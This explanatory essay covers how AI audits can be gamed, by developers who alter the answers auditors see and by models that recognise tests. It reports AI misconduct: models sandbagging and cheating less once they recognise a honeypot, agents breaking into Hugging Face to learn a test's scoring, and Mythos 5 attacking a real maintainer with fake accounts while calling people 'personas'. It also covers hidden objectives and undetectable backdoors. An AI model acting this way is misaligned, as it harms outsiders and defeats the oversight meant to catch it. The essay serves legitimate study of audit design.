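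An insurer that knows the auditor's labels changes the five wrongful denials and five correct ones. This removes five errors and adds five, so the total is still 10 and the audit finds nothing suspicious. An insurer that doesn't know the labels might pick ten of the group's 30 denials at random. On average it hits only 1.7 of the five wrongful ones, and its errors rise to about 17:

10 − 1.7 + 8.3 ≈ 17

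The number varies by chance, and the threshold of 15 catches the insurer about 81% of the time. A real insurer would probably be caught less often, because it could change the denials its model was least sure about, which are more likely to be wrong.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this kind of manipulation on US census records, where models predicted who had a job, and on photographs of celebrities, where models predicted features such as a smile. They used four published methods for making models fairer, but applied them only to the answers the auditor would see. Developers could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups, which was almost always the model's entire gap.

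They then gave the auditor between 100 and 5,000 privately labelled examples and set the threshold according to the most accurate model they could train. For recognising smiles, the amount of unfairness a developer could hide fell towards zero as the number of examples grew. In the other three cases they show, some unfairness stayed hidden however many examples the auditor had. Recognising a smile is easy, so an honest developer's model makes few errors and the auditor can set a strict threshold. On a harder task, the auditor has to tolerate more errors, and a developer can hide altered answers among them. Judging insurance claims is probably one of the harder tasks, since experienced adjusters often disagree.

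Even with private labels, the auditor in the mathematical version of the problem has no chance of detecting the best manipulation if the correct answers show no gap between the groups. This is because the developer moves its answers the shortest distance to equal approval rates, which never takes them further from the correct ones. The auditor has a better chance when the correct answers differ between the groups, because the developer then has to make more mistakes to equalise approval rates.

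### Catching special answers

All these results assume that the developer can recognise the auditor's queries. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues chose this as the worst case and assumed that all the queries arrive at once, so the developer can plan its answers together. They also report that regulators currently have to notify companies before an audit. Giving the auditor special answers is much riskier for the developer if the queries arrive one at a time, through the same channel as everyone else's.

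Unannounced queries are easiest to send to a service that anyone can use, such as a chatbot. To test the insurer this way, an auditor would need policies in invented names, convincing medical bills, and probably a regulator's permission to submit them. Even then, the queries would measure only the model's behavior at the time, and the insurer could change the model later.

An auditor who compares the system's answers with users' own records doesn't need to disguise the test or know which decisions were correct. Suppose the auditor resubmits the 100 claims the insurer has already decided, and 20 of the policyholders, chosen at random, show the auditor their original decision letters. If the insurer has changed ten answers to look fair, there is about a 90% chance that at least one letter contradicts the answer the auditor received. The insurer can avoid contradictions by repeating all its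 original decisions, but then the auditor sees the real gap.

This works only if the insurer doesn't know which policyholders are helping. The auditor also needs a way to tell manipulation from an ordinary update, because the insurer may have retrained its model since it sent the letters. An auditor could ask for the version that made the original decisions, or use letters from the week of the audit. An auditor can't calculate a denial rate from volunteers' letters, but a contradiction is informative whoever finds it. Giglietto found such a contradiction by comparing two of Facebook's own publications.

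### Gaming under continuous monitoring

To catch later changes, an auditor has to keep checking. The simplest method is to send the old queries again, but a developer who follows the consistency rule will pass. New queries are better, and Godinot's thesis proposes a way to detect a change in a model from only a few answers. If an insurer retrains its model every month, most changes will be legitimate, so detecting one is only the auditor's first step.

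Companies can also game monitoring itself. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a firm that reports a figure every six months for six years, while an auditor checks some of the 12 reports. The auditor flags a report if it differs from the true figure by more than the margin of error for the sample behind it:

|reported − true| > 1.96 × √(reported × (1 − reported) / n)

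For a reported rate of 50%, the margin is 3.1 percentage points with a sample of 1,000 and 9.8 points with a sample of 100. A firm that exaggerates by five points would therefore be within the margin if it used the smaller sample. The table gives the average round in which the auditor first caught each of three kinds of gaming, counting the first report as round 0. In every case, the firm knew the auditor's policy and any fixed dates in advance.

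| What the firm does | One audit | Every third report | Four randomly chosen reports | Every third report, with a minimum sample of 500 | Every fourth report, then all of them after a suspicious gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds five points to every report | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Adds five points only when no audit is due | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Adds five points and cuts the sample to 100 | Never | Never | Never | 2.0 | Never |

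More frequent audits don't catch a developer who exaggerates results from a small sample, because the exaggeration falls within the margin of error every time. Under the last policy, the auditor noticed the gap and at least doubled the number of audits, but still couldn't formally flag a report. A minimum sample size solves this, though it would also penalise an honest firm with few cases to report.

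An auditor can catch firms that behave only when an audit is due by keeping the dates secret. When Burnat and Davidson hid the four random audit dates, a firm that exaggerated every time was caught in round 1.3 on average. A firm that guessed the dates and reported honestly on those lasted until round 2.1 on average. The auditor caught both firms in all 30 simulations. The dates were also random in the main experiment, but this gave no protection because the firm knew which dates had been drawn.

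Firms can also choose the definition that gives the most favourable result. In another simulation, the firm calculated its figure in five defensible ways and reported the highest. An auditor who checked every third report caught it in round 2.7 on average. But this auditor would wrongly flag an honest firm about 5% of the time at each check, or nearly 20% over four checks. A stricter standard of proof reduces these false alarms but delays detection to round 4.2.

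The benchmark's figures are useful for comparing audit policies, but they don't show how often real firms cheat or how quickly a real auditor would catch them. Burnat and Davidson chose settings that would trigger each kind of gaming, and their simulated firm faces no penalty and carries on after the auditor catches it. The simulated auditor also knows the true figure at every check. To find that figure at the insurer, an auditor would need independent adjusters to review a new sample of files each time, including the handwritten ones that never reach the model.

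## When the model itself behaves differently under test

Even if an insurer gives the auditor the right model and doesn't change it afterwards, the audit's result may not hold in ordinary work, because the model may recognise the audit and behave differently during it.

### Evaluation awareness, sandbagging and context

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that a model may state this recognition in its written reasoning or show it only in its internal activity. Awareness alone doesn't spoil a test, because a model may behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. cheema calls a model evaluation-invariant to the extent that it does so. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its constitution, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models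 to behave.

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately scores below its real ability. It matters most in tests for dangerous skills, because a developer may release a model that seems unable to hack. A model usually needs some way to recognise a test in order to sandbag, but it can recognise one and still perform at its full ability.

A model can also behave differently under test without recognising that it is being tested. Suppose the insurer's model denies files with missing pages. If real files often lack a page but the auditor's files are all complete, the model will do better in the audit than in ordinary work. A more representative sample fixes this problem, but it fixes evaluation awareness only if the model can't tell the sample from ordinary work.

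### The argument that awareness undermines tests

The usual argument is that models recognise tests, that their behaviour depends on this, and that test results therefore don't carry over to use. It needs one more premise, which is that models suspect a test more often during tests than in ordinary use. Let q be the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, and u the same share in ordinary use. Let b₁ be its failure rate when it suspects a test and b₀ its failure rate when it doesn't. Then:

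Failure rate in use − failure rate in test = (q − u) × (b₀ − b₁)

Suppose the insurer's model classifies 90% of the auditor's files and 10% of ordinary ones as likely tests. It wrongly denies 0.5% of valid requests in the files it classifies this way and 3% in the rest. The auditor will measure a wrongful-denial rate of about 0.75%, which seems to support the insurer's claim, but the rate in ordinary work is 2.75%. The gap disappears if the model classifies the same share of files as likely tests in both settings, or if the classification doesn't affect its decisions. The formula also assumes that this classification is the only relevant difference between the audit and ordinary work.

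### How often models suspect a test

Most published figures are estimates of q. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

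The 96% is a high value of q, but considering a possibility is weaker than accepting it. The report also gives no matching figure for ordinary use. That figure is unlikely to be zero, since some models state that they are in a simulation even when doing real work.

Anthropic used a stricter measure, in which an investigator with interpretability tools examined the model's internal activity and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. cheema reports that, by this measure, awareness affected 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the choices changed, or even whether they became better or worse. A reader who knows q but not b₀ − b₁ can't correct the test results.

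Counting how often models write that they suspect a test gives only a minimum for how often they suspect one, because they can do more and more reasoning without writing it down. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Noticing a test is surely easier than solving such problems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its own assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

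### Whether awareness changes behaviour

An experimenter can check whether a model behaves differently under test by giving it the same task with and without a sign that it is a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, did this at OpenAI with long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured raised its success rate substantially if the description was right and lowered it substantially if the description was wrong.

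Hsu and Arnesen also compared evaluations with similar decisions in real use. All six models they studied did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what the usual argument predicts. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose. A test can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is.

A smaller experiment produced a result in the other direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into cheating. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is compatible with OpenAI's because the added line showed that the task was a test and also hinted that the test was about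 conduct.

Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time across all of peralice's honeypots, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable scoring, and peralice's impression was that it exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If that is right, Fable 5.2's good score on honeypots comes partly from recognising them. The work took a couple of days, and peralice describes it as very tentative.

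A model trained to score well therefore benefits from knowing what a test measures, and may try to find out. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test. METR, investigating on OpenAI's terms, judged from the agents' records that their main motive was to learn how the test was scored, more than to steal the answers. An auditor who assumes a model can know only what is in the prompt may underestimate q.

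### The replay of AISI's incident

The same month, AISI ran a test of hacking skill with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. Its reasoning referred to the people involved as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise.

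If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the maintainer was fictional, correcting that mistake should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run without internet access. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its working record with a summary. The team edited that summary just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the target.

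After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its attack rate did not fall, and it attacked in every sample even with all 16 edits. When the team also added a section ordering it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Most of the other models tested showed a similar gap between answers and actions, although the size of the gap depended on the wording. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

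Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid justifications the team found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the task to continue. A developer therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model wrote that nobody real was involved.

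The replay has its own weakness, because it was also a simulation and depended on edited notes. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) warns that such experiments may be compromised if a model can recognise that someone has inserted or altered its earlier messages. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because the model so often recognised the simulation.

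To find out how widespread the behaviour was, the team then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
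| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros in the table are not equally reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go ahead. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reason for holding back. But the newer Claude models suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

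GPT-6 Astra's 32% may instead be too high. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might behave better where the harm would be real. AISI still recommends treating misconduct in a recognised simulation as important evidence. Its own incident supports this, because Mythos 5 was wrong about the maintainer, and an auditor can't count on a model being right next time. Good behaviour in a recognised test is weaker evidence, because the model may have behaved well only for the test.

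### Models that respond to who is asking

A model can also react to who the auditor is. Some coding tools put the user's e-mail address in the text the model reads. *User awareness in frontier models*, an August 2026 study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues for the research organisation Transluce, gave Claude models 280 user identities: 70 each of famous people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity. The model had to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade another answer, or respond to a borderline request.

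With famous AI people, the models were on average 1.4 percentage points less confident in their predictions of their own behaviour than with ordinary users, and their grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. These differences are tiny, but some individuals produced much larger ones. Confidence fell by 5 percentage points for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and the model was 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. It was 14 percentage points more likely to be suspicious of such requests from Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of the AI industry.

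This is a form of sensitivity to context, and only partly evaluation awareness. In their reasoning, the two Claude models mentioned a possible test in 1.5% of trials and recognising the user in 0.84%, though Zhong and colleagues could see only summaries of that reasoning. They repeated two of the tasks on 24 models from six families, comparing Askell with ordinary users. Her name lowered stated confidence in 22 of the models, and the fall was statistically significant in 16. Older models often mentioned recognising the user (GLM-4.6 did in 64% of cases), but the latest GPT and Claude models did so less than 3% of the time, so a monitor that reads their reasoning would miss nearly all of this effect.

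The tasks mostly measured what models report about themselves, which may differ from what they do, as it did for Mythos 5. The names that matter most also vary by model. In a full run on another model, GLM-5.2, the name of the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest effect, and Askell's ranked 45th. An auditor can avoid much of the problem with little effort by using accounts that look like ordinary customers'. But Zhong and colleagues point out that tests with invented names may miss how a model treats real and powerful people.

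### Auditing games

If a model might hide a flaw, an auditor needs to know how often the available methods would find one. Auditing games measure this. The organisers train a flaw into a model, auditors who don't know the flaw examine the model, and the organisers compare the auditors' conclusions with the actual flaw. Kaur found that AI laboratories almost never publish the chance that a test catches a system known to be bad, which these games can measure.

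Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to give whatever answers it expected reward models to favour. Reward models are the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and they have biases that a model can exploit. Of the four teams that investigated the model, the three with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not.

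The result supports giving auditors more access, but it can't show whether the teams succeeded because they had the weights or because they had the data. The successful teams searched the training data, probed the model's behaviour and used tools that break its internal activity into interpretable parts. The training data included documents describing the reward models' supposed biases, and auditors looking for a natural flaw would probably not have such a clue. Three successes out of three are statistically consistent with a success rate as low as 29%, and all the teams examined the same model.

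*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes AISI's game on sandbagging, which went worse for the auditors. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and the other team could not reliably tell which ones did. The underperforming models imitated weaker models well enough to defeat black-box methods, and methods that examined internal activity were also unreliable.

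Further training worked better. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. That uncertainty often doesn't matter in a test of dangerous abilities, because the auditor mainly needs to know what the model can do. But the auditor needs permission to train the model, which few outsiders have.

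*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which made it possible to examine many more models. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring a country. Asking a model directly does not reveal its behaviour. The agent did best with black-box tools that used other models to write varied questions. White-box tools sometimes helped, but several tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent, which had to decide when to use them and interpret their output.

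This seems to conflict with the result of Marks and colleagues, but their winning teams were people and had the training data. Access helps only to the extent that the auditor can use it. Some tools also miss certain flaws. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues with activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. They built one oracle from a model with a planted fixation on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation it had inherited and caught the other. An oracle built from the model under audit may therefore inherit the flaw the auditor is looking for.

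Planted flaws differ from natural ones in ways that could make them easier or harder to find. Organisers usually add a single flaw in a short burst of extra training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that such training can leave signs of its subject even when the model processes unrelated text. But organisers also often train a model to deny its flaw, which ordinary training may not do. In *AuditBench*, models trained on documents about a behaviour were easier to catch than models trained on examples of it. The method of planting a flaw therefore affects the score, and nobody knows which method produces flaws most like natural ones.

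AISI came across Mythos 5's readiness to attack strangers while testing for something else, and nobody had planted it. The success rate in an auditing game, where organisers plant a flaw for auditors to find, is therefore a poor estimate of how many natural flaws an audit would catch. Failure in a game is more informative, because if auditors can't find a planted flaw, a clean report based on the same methods is weak evidence that a model has no flaws.

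### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better methods will not catch every planted flaw. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can give a model a secret trigger that no efficient test can detect, meaning that no such test can tell the model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

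They proved this under two sets of assumptions. If the auditor has only black-box access, the result holds for any classifier, provided unforgeable digital signatures exist. The trigger works like a signature. Anyone with the secret key can slightly change an input to get the decision they want, and nobody else can feasibly find any input on which the honest and backdoored models differ. An auditor who has the weights, however, might notice the part of the model that checks the signature.

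The other proof covers an auditor who has the weights and the training data, but it applies only to some simple networks with randomly chosen components. The trainer follows the normal procedure and tampers only with the random choices. The proof also assumes that no computer can efficiently solve certain mathematical problems. It does not show that someone could hide a backdoor in an ordinarily trained language model from an auditor who has its weights.

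Complete verifiers don't contradict these results, because they can take impossibly long to run. A cryptographic trigger is more likely to be planted deliberately, since ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. For example, a contractor who trains the insurer's fraud filter could plant a trigger and sell the key to a fraudster. Neither the insurer nor its auditor could find the trigger by testing, however many bills they tried.

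They might still be able to make it useless. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proved that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose the correct payment for a bill is 80% of the hospital charges plus 50% of the drug costs. A bill for €100 in hospital charges and €40 in drugs should earn €100, but this one carries a trigger, and the contractor's model would pay €1,000. The auditor never shows the model that bill. Instead, the auditor splits it at random into two others and adds the answers:

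| Bill shown to the model | Hospital | Drugs | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random part | €70 | €10 | €61 |
| Remainder | €30 | €30 | €39 |
| Total | €100 | €40 | €100 |

The fraudster controls the original bill but not the random split, so the trigger is very unlikely to appear in either part. If each part looks like a random bill and the model is wrong on at most 1% of random bills, the total is right at least 98% of the time.

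The method depends on the structure of the correct answers, regardless of the model's internals. Here, the right payment for the whole bill is the sum of the right payments for its parts. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that versions of the method work when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, and for one broader mathematical class. The insurer could protect its arithmetic this way but not its medical judgements, because whether a patient needed a week in hospital can't be worked out by adding separate judgements about each half of the week.

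## Publishing tests or keeping them secret

A regulator that tests every insurer's claims model once a year has to choose how much to tell the insurers beforehand and the public afterwards. Insurers that know everything about the test can prepare for it without improving their models, but nobody outside the regulator can check whether the test was any good if it is kept entirely secret.

### Five things a regulator could publish

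People who argue about "transparency" often have different things in mind. The regulator faces at least five separate choices:

| What it could publish | Who gains | How an insurer could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| The standard: fewer than 1% of valid requests denied | Policyholders learn what they can expect, and insurers what to build | Neglect whatever the standard leaves out, such as delays |
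| The method: a random sample of last year's files, judged by independent adjusters | Statisticians can look for bias | Keep awkward files out of the records the sample comes from |
| The test files and correct decisions | Anyone can find mistakes and repeat the test | Train the model on the answers |
| The scoring rule: a request unanswered after 60 days counts as denied | Insurers can reproduce their scores | Answer on day 59 by asking for another document |
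| The results | Policyholders can compare insurers | Submit many versions and learn from each score |

The standard is the easiest part to justify publishing, because if it covers what matters, developers can't game it without complying with it. The test files are the most dangerous to publish, because a model can memorise 2,000 answers without getting better at the job. The correct decisions are sensitive even without the files, because a developer who knows what the auditor expects can always give answers that look believable and fair.

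### The dispute over bank stress tests

Bank supervisors have argued about whether to publish their tests for longer than AI auditors have. Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, calculates how much capital each large bank would have left after a hypothetical recession. It uses models to project each bank's losses under a scenario that describes the recession. A bank with larger projected losses has to hold more capital. For years the Federal Reserve described its models only in general terms, but in 2019 it began to release more about certain equations and to show how the models treat hypothetical loan portfolios.

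The banks wanted more disclosure because a bank can't contest a mistake in a model it can't see, and its capital requirement may jump from one year to the next for reasons it can't discover. ABA Banking Journal (2025) quotes Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, as criticising "limited transparency, unreasonable year-over-year volatility" and the lack of a meaningful way to appeal. The bank associations that sued over the secrecy welcomed the prospect of public review of the models.

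Outsiders found mistakes in GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems used to test AI. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the original set, but after other researchers corrected the faulty items, Llama made eight times as many as Claude. If the problems had been secret, only their owner could have found this out.

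Supporters of secrecy argue that banks would adapt to published models. Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, said in 2016 that full disclosure would let banks arrange their portfolios around the models' parameters and take risks where the test measures them poorly. Governor Michael Barr, who voted against opening the models, expects banks to buy assets whose risks the models underestimate and to add temporary hedges that would not last through a real crisis. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) also warns of a "model monoculture", in which banks stop doing their own risk analysis and crowd into the same favoured assets.

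Mathematics tests also provide some evidence for keeping tests secret. Cruz and Aji report that when researchers wrote new problems to match GSM8k, accuracy fell by up to 13% for models in the Phi and Mistral families. Those models had apparently learned something about the public problems that didn't carry over to new ones.

Barr also objects that when a regulator asks for comments on a model, banks will criticize the parts that raise their capital requirements and keep quiet about the parts that are too lenient. Each round of comments may therefore make the test easier. An insurance regulator would have the same problem, because insurers employ statisticians and most policyholders don't.

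### What the theory says

*Strategic Classification* (2016), by Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters, treats a published test as a game in which the tester announces a rule and each test-taker then changes their features if the benefit of passing outweighs the burden of changing them.

Suppose the regulator scores insurers' models out of 100 and wants to pass those that deserve at least 60. An insurer can add cosmetic points for €1 million each, and passing is worth €15 million. If the regulator publishes a pass mark of 60, every insurer that deserves at least 45 will pass, buying points if it needs them. If it publishes 75 instead, only those that deserve at least 60 will find it worthwhile to pass. The regulator then passes the right insurers despite the inflated scores, but those that deserve between 60 and 75 have to spend money on cosmetic points.

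Hardt and colleagues proved that a tester can efficiently calculate a nearly optimal rule for a certain class of cost functions, but the tester has to know those costs. If large insurers can raise their scores at half the cost the tester assumed, a pass mark of 75 will let some bad insurers through.

Secrecy can make verdicts less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies people who have to guess a rule from other people's results, and calls the extra errors caused by secrecy the price of opacity. Suppose the regulator keeps its pass mark of 75 secret and the insurers think it is 60. An insurer that deserves 65 sees no need for extra points, so it wrongly fails. If a tenth of insurers deserve between 60 and 75, secrecy raises the error rate from zero to 10%.

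There is a general lower limit on this cost. Let D be the share of insurers whose verdict changes because the rule is secret, and e the error rate when it is public:

Extra errors from secrecy ≥ D − 2e

When secrecy changes a verdict, either the public verdict or the secret one must be wrong. If secrecy changes a share D of all verdicts, and a share e are wrong under the public rule, then at least D − e are wrong under the secret rule. Secrecy therefore increases the share of wrong verdicts by at least D − 2e. This result assumes that the rule is the same whether or not it is published. A regulator that was sure nobody could guess anything could instead secretly set the mark at 60 and get honest scores, but insurers would soon start to learn from one another's results.

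Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analyse the banks' choice directly. In their example, a safe asset always pays $1. A risky asset pays $2 in normal times and some smaller amount, ω, in a crisis. The bank knows ω, but the regulator's model gives only a rough estimate of it. Suppose the chance of a crisis is 10%, and a crisis would do $8.50 of damage to others if the bank holds the risky asset. Compared with the safe asset, the expected gains from the risky one are:

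Bank's gain = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1ω − 1 = 0.8 + 0.1ω

Society's gain = 0.8 + 0.1ω − 0.85 = 0.1ω − 0.05

The bank always prefers the risky asset, whereas society prefers it only if ω is at least 0.5. If the regulator reveals an estimate high enough to pass, the bank games the test by buying the asset even when it knows that ω is 0.3.

Now suppose the regulator keeps its estimate secret and failing the test costs the bank $2. When ω is 0.7, buying is worth the risk only if the bank has at least a 70% chance of passing. If the bank thinks its chance is 60%, it will avoid an asset society would like it to hold. The regulator can fix this by making the test easier. If the chance of passing rises to 75% when ω is 0.7 and to 40% when ω is 0.3, the bank will buy only the good asset. Leitner and Williams prove that secrecy is better than full disclosure whenever the regulator can set the pass mark freely.

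They also find exceptions. If a bank is very eager to take risks, it may be best to combine a hard test with a hint about whether the asset is likely to pass. If banks differ enough but face the same pass mark, full transparency is better than full secrecy, because no single mark suits them all. The journal version, Leitner and Williams (2023), adds that some disclosure can also be best when capital shortfalls do little damage.

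The same excess of caution could harm policyholders. An insurer that fears failing an unknown fraud test may reject every unusual bill, including valid ones from small foreign clinics. Travel insurers and health insurers have very different files, so a regulator that sets one pass mark for both may be unusual.

### What the Federal Reserve decided

The Federal Reserve has chosen to make its tests more open. Bank associations sued it in December 2024. In October 2025 it released details of its models and asked for comments (Federal Reserve, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability Proposals Q&As*, 2025). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) describes two proposals, one on the models and future disclosure and the other on the scenarios for the 2026 test.

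The Federal Reserve (2026) finalized the changes on 30 September. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports a 6–1 vote. The public can now comment every year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. From 2028, each bank's capital requirement will also depend on the average of its last two test results. The Federal Reserve expects the package to halve yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. The fullest account is a Chinese news report by 鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*.

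Barr cast the only dissenting vote. He had calculated that three of the revised models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. That increase comes from changing the models, not from publishing them. The Federal Reserve expected changes to a fourth model, which projects banks' income, to offset most of the increase. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the income model relies on the industry's own estimates and so gives banks a reason to make optimistic ones.

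Barr's main complaint here is that the proposal accepted that gaming would increase but never estimated by how much. In Barr (2026), *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, he raised the separate problem that the Board planned to leave banks' capital buffers at old levels instead of updating them from the 2026 test. He blamed the comment process for the delay.

It is too early to say who was right. All the large banks passed in 2026, but that could mean either that they were strong or that the test was easy. Better evidence would come from how their portfolios change over the next few years, especially whether they move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, would avoid the problem by no longer using the test to set capital requirements. Supervisors could then use it to look for weaknesses, and banks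 would have less reason to game it.

### How a secret test wears out

A regulator that keeps its test files secret still reveals information about them each time it reports a score. Suppose it has 1,000 files and tells developers only the percentage of decisions their model got right. A developer submits 400 sets of random answers. By luck, some score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. By combining the sets according to their scores, the developer can get about 69% of the secret files right, but would still get only 50% of new files right.

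Few developers would do this on purpose, but an honest team that keeps tuning its model to the reported score does much the same thing more slowly.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a remedy in *The reusable holdout* (2015). A holdout is a set of data that developers keep aside for testing. In an audit, the insurer would have practice files and the auditor would have secret ones. The auditor scores each new model on both sets. If the two scores are close, the auditor reports only the practice score, which the insurer already knows. If they differ by more than a threshold, the auditor reports the secret score with random noise added. The auditor also adds noise to the threshold so the insurer can't locate it exactly. After reporting a fixed number of secret scores, the auditor retires the secret files.

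The method works because an insurer learns about the secret files only when it has tuned its model too closely to the practice files. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of questions the auditor can answer accurately may grow exponentially with the number of secret files, as long as few questions reveal a disagreement between the practice and secret files. When they tested the method on data with random labels, repeated use of an ordinary holdout made a worthless classifier look clearly better than guessing, but the protected holdout did not.

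The noise makes the scores less precise, which matters for the insurer's accuracy claim. If the threshold is one percentage point, a model that wrongly denies 0.6% of the practice files and 1.4% of the secret ones gets a reported score of 0.6%. The auditor could use a smaller threshold with many more files, or use the protected holdout during development and fresh files for the final verdict.

The method also limits only the information that leaks through scores. If the insurer runs the model on its own servers, it receives the test files and can keep copies.

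### When noise tells the developer where to look good

Auditors may also add noise to the figures they publish to protect the people in the test data. Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any published result. A privacy budget limits how much the published figures can reveal in total. Auditors can give some figures a larger share of the budget, which makes those figures more accurate and the others noisier.

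In *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) model an auditor that announces how it has divided the budget and how much staff time it will spend following up each figure. The developer responds by working hardest on the problems the auditor can see best.

Their worked example has three kinds of harm, each starting at 1, and the auditor considers the first kind three times as important as each of the other two. For the insurer, these could be excess denials in three groups of policyholders.

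| | Equal attention | More attention to the first group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of follow-up | 33%, 33%, 33% | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| Privacy budget | 1, 1, 1 | 2.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Harm remaining | 0.84, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.69, 0.95, 0.95 |
| Weighted harm | 4.19 | 3.97 |
| Weighted harm, counting mainly what the audit sees poorly | 3.31 | 2.74 |

Favouring the first group reduces the last figure by 17% but slightly raises the unweighted total of the three harms, from 2.51 to 2.59. The second plan is better only for someone who agrees that the first group matters more, so the auditor should at least publish the weights it used.

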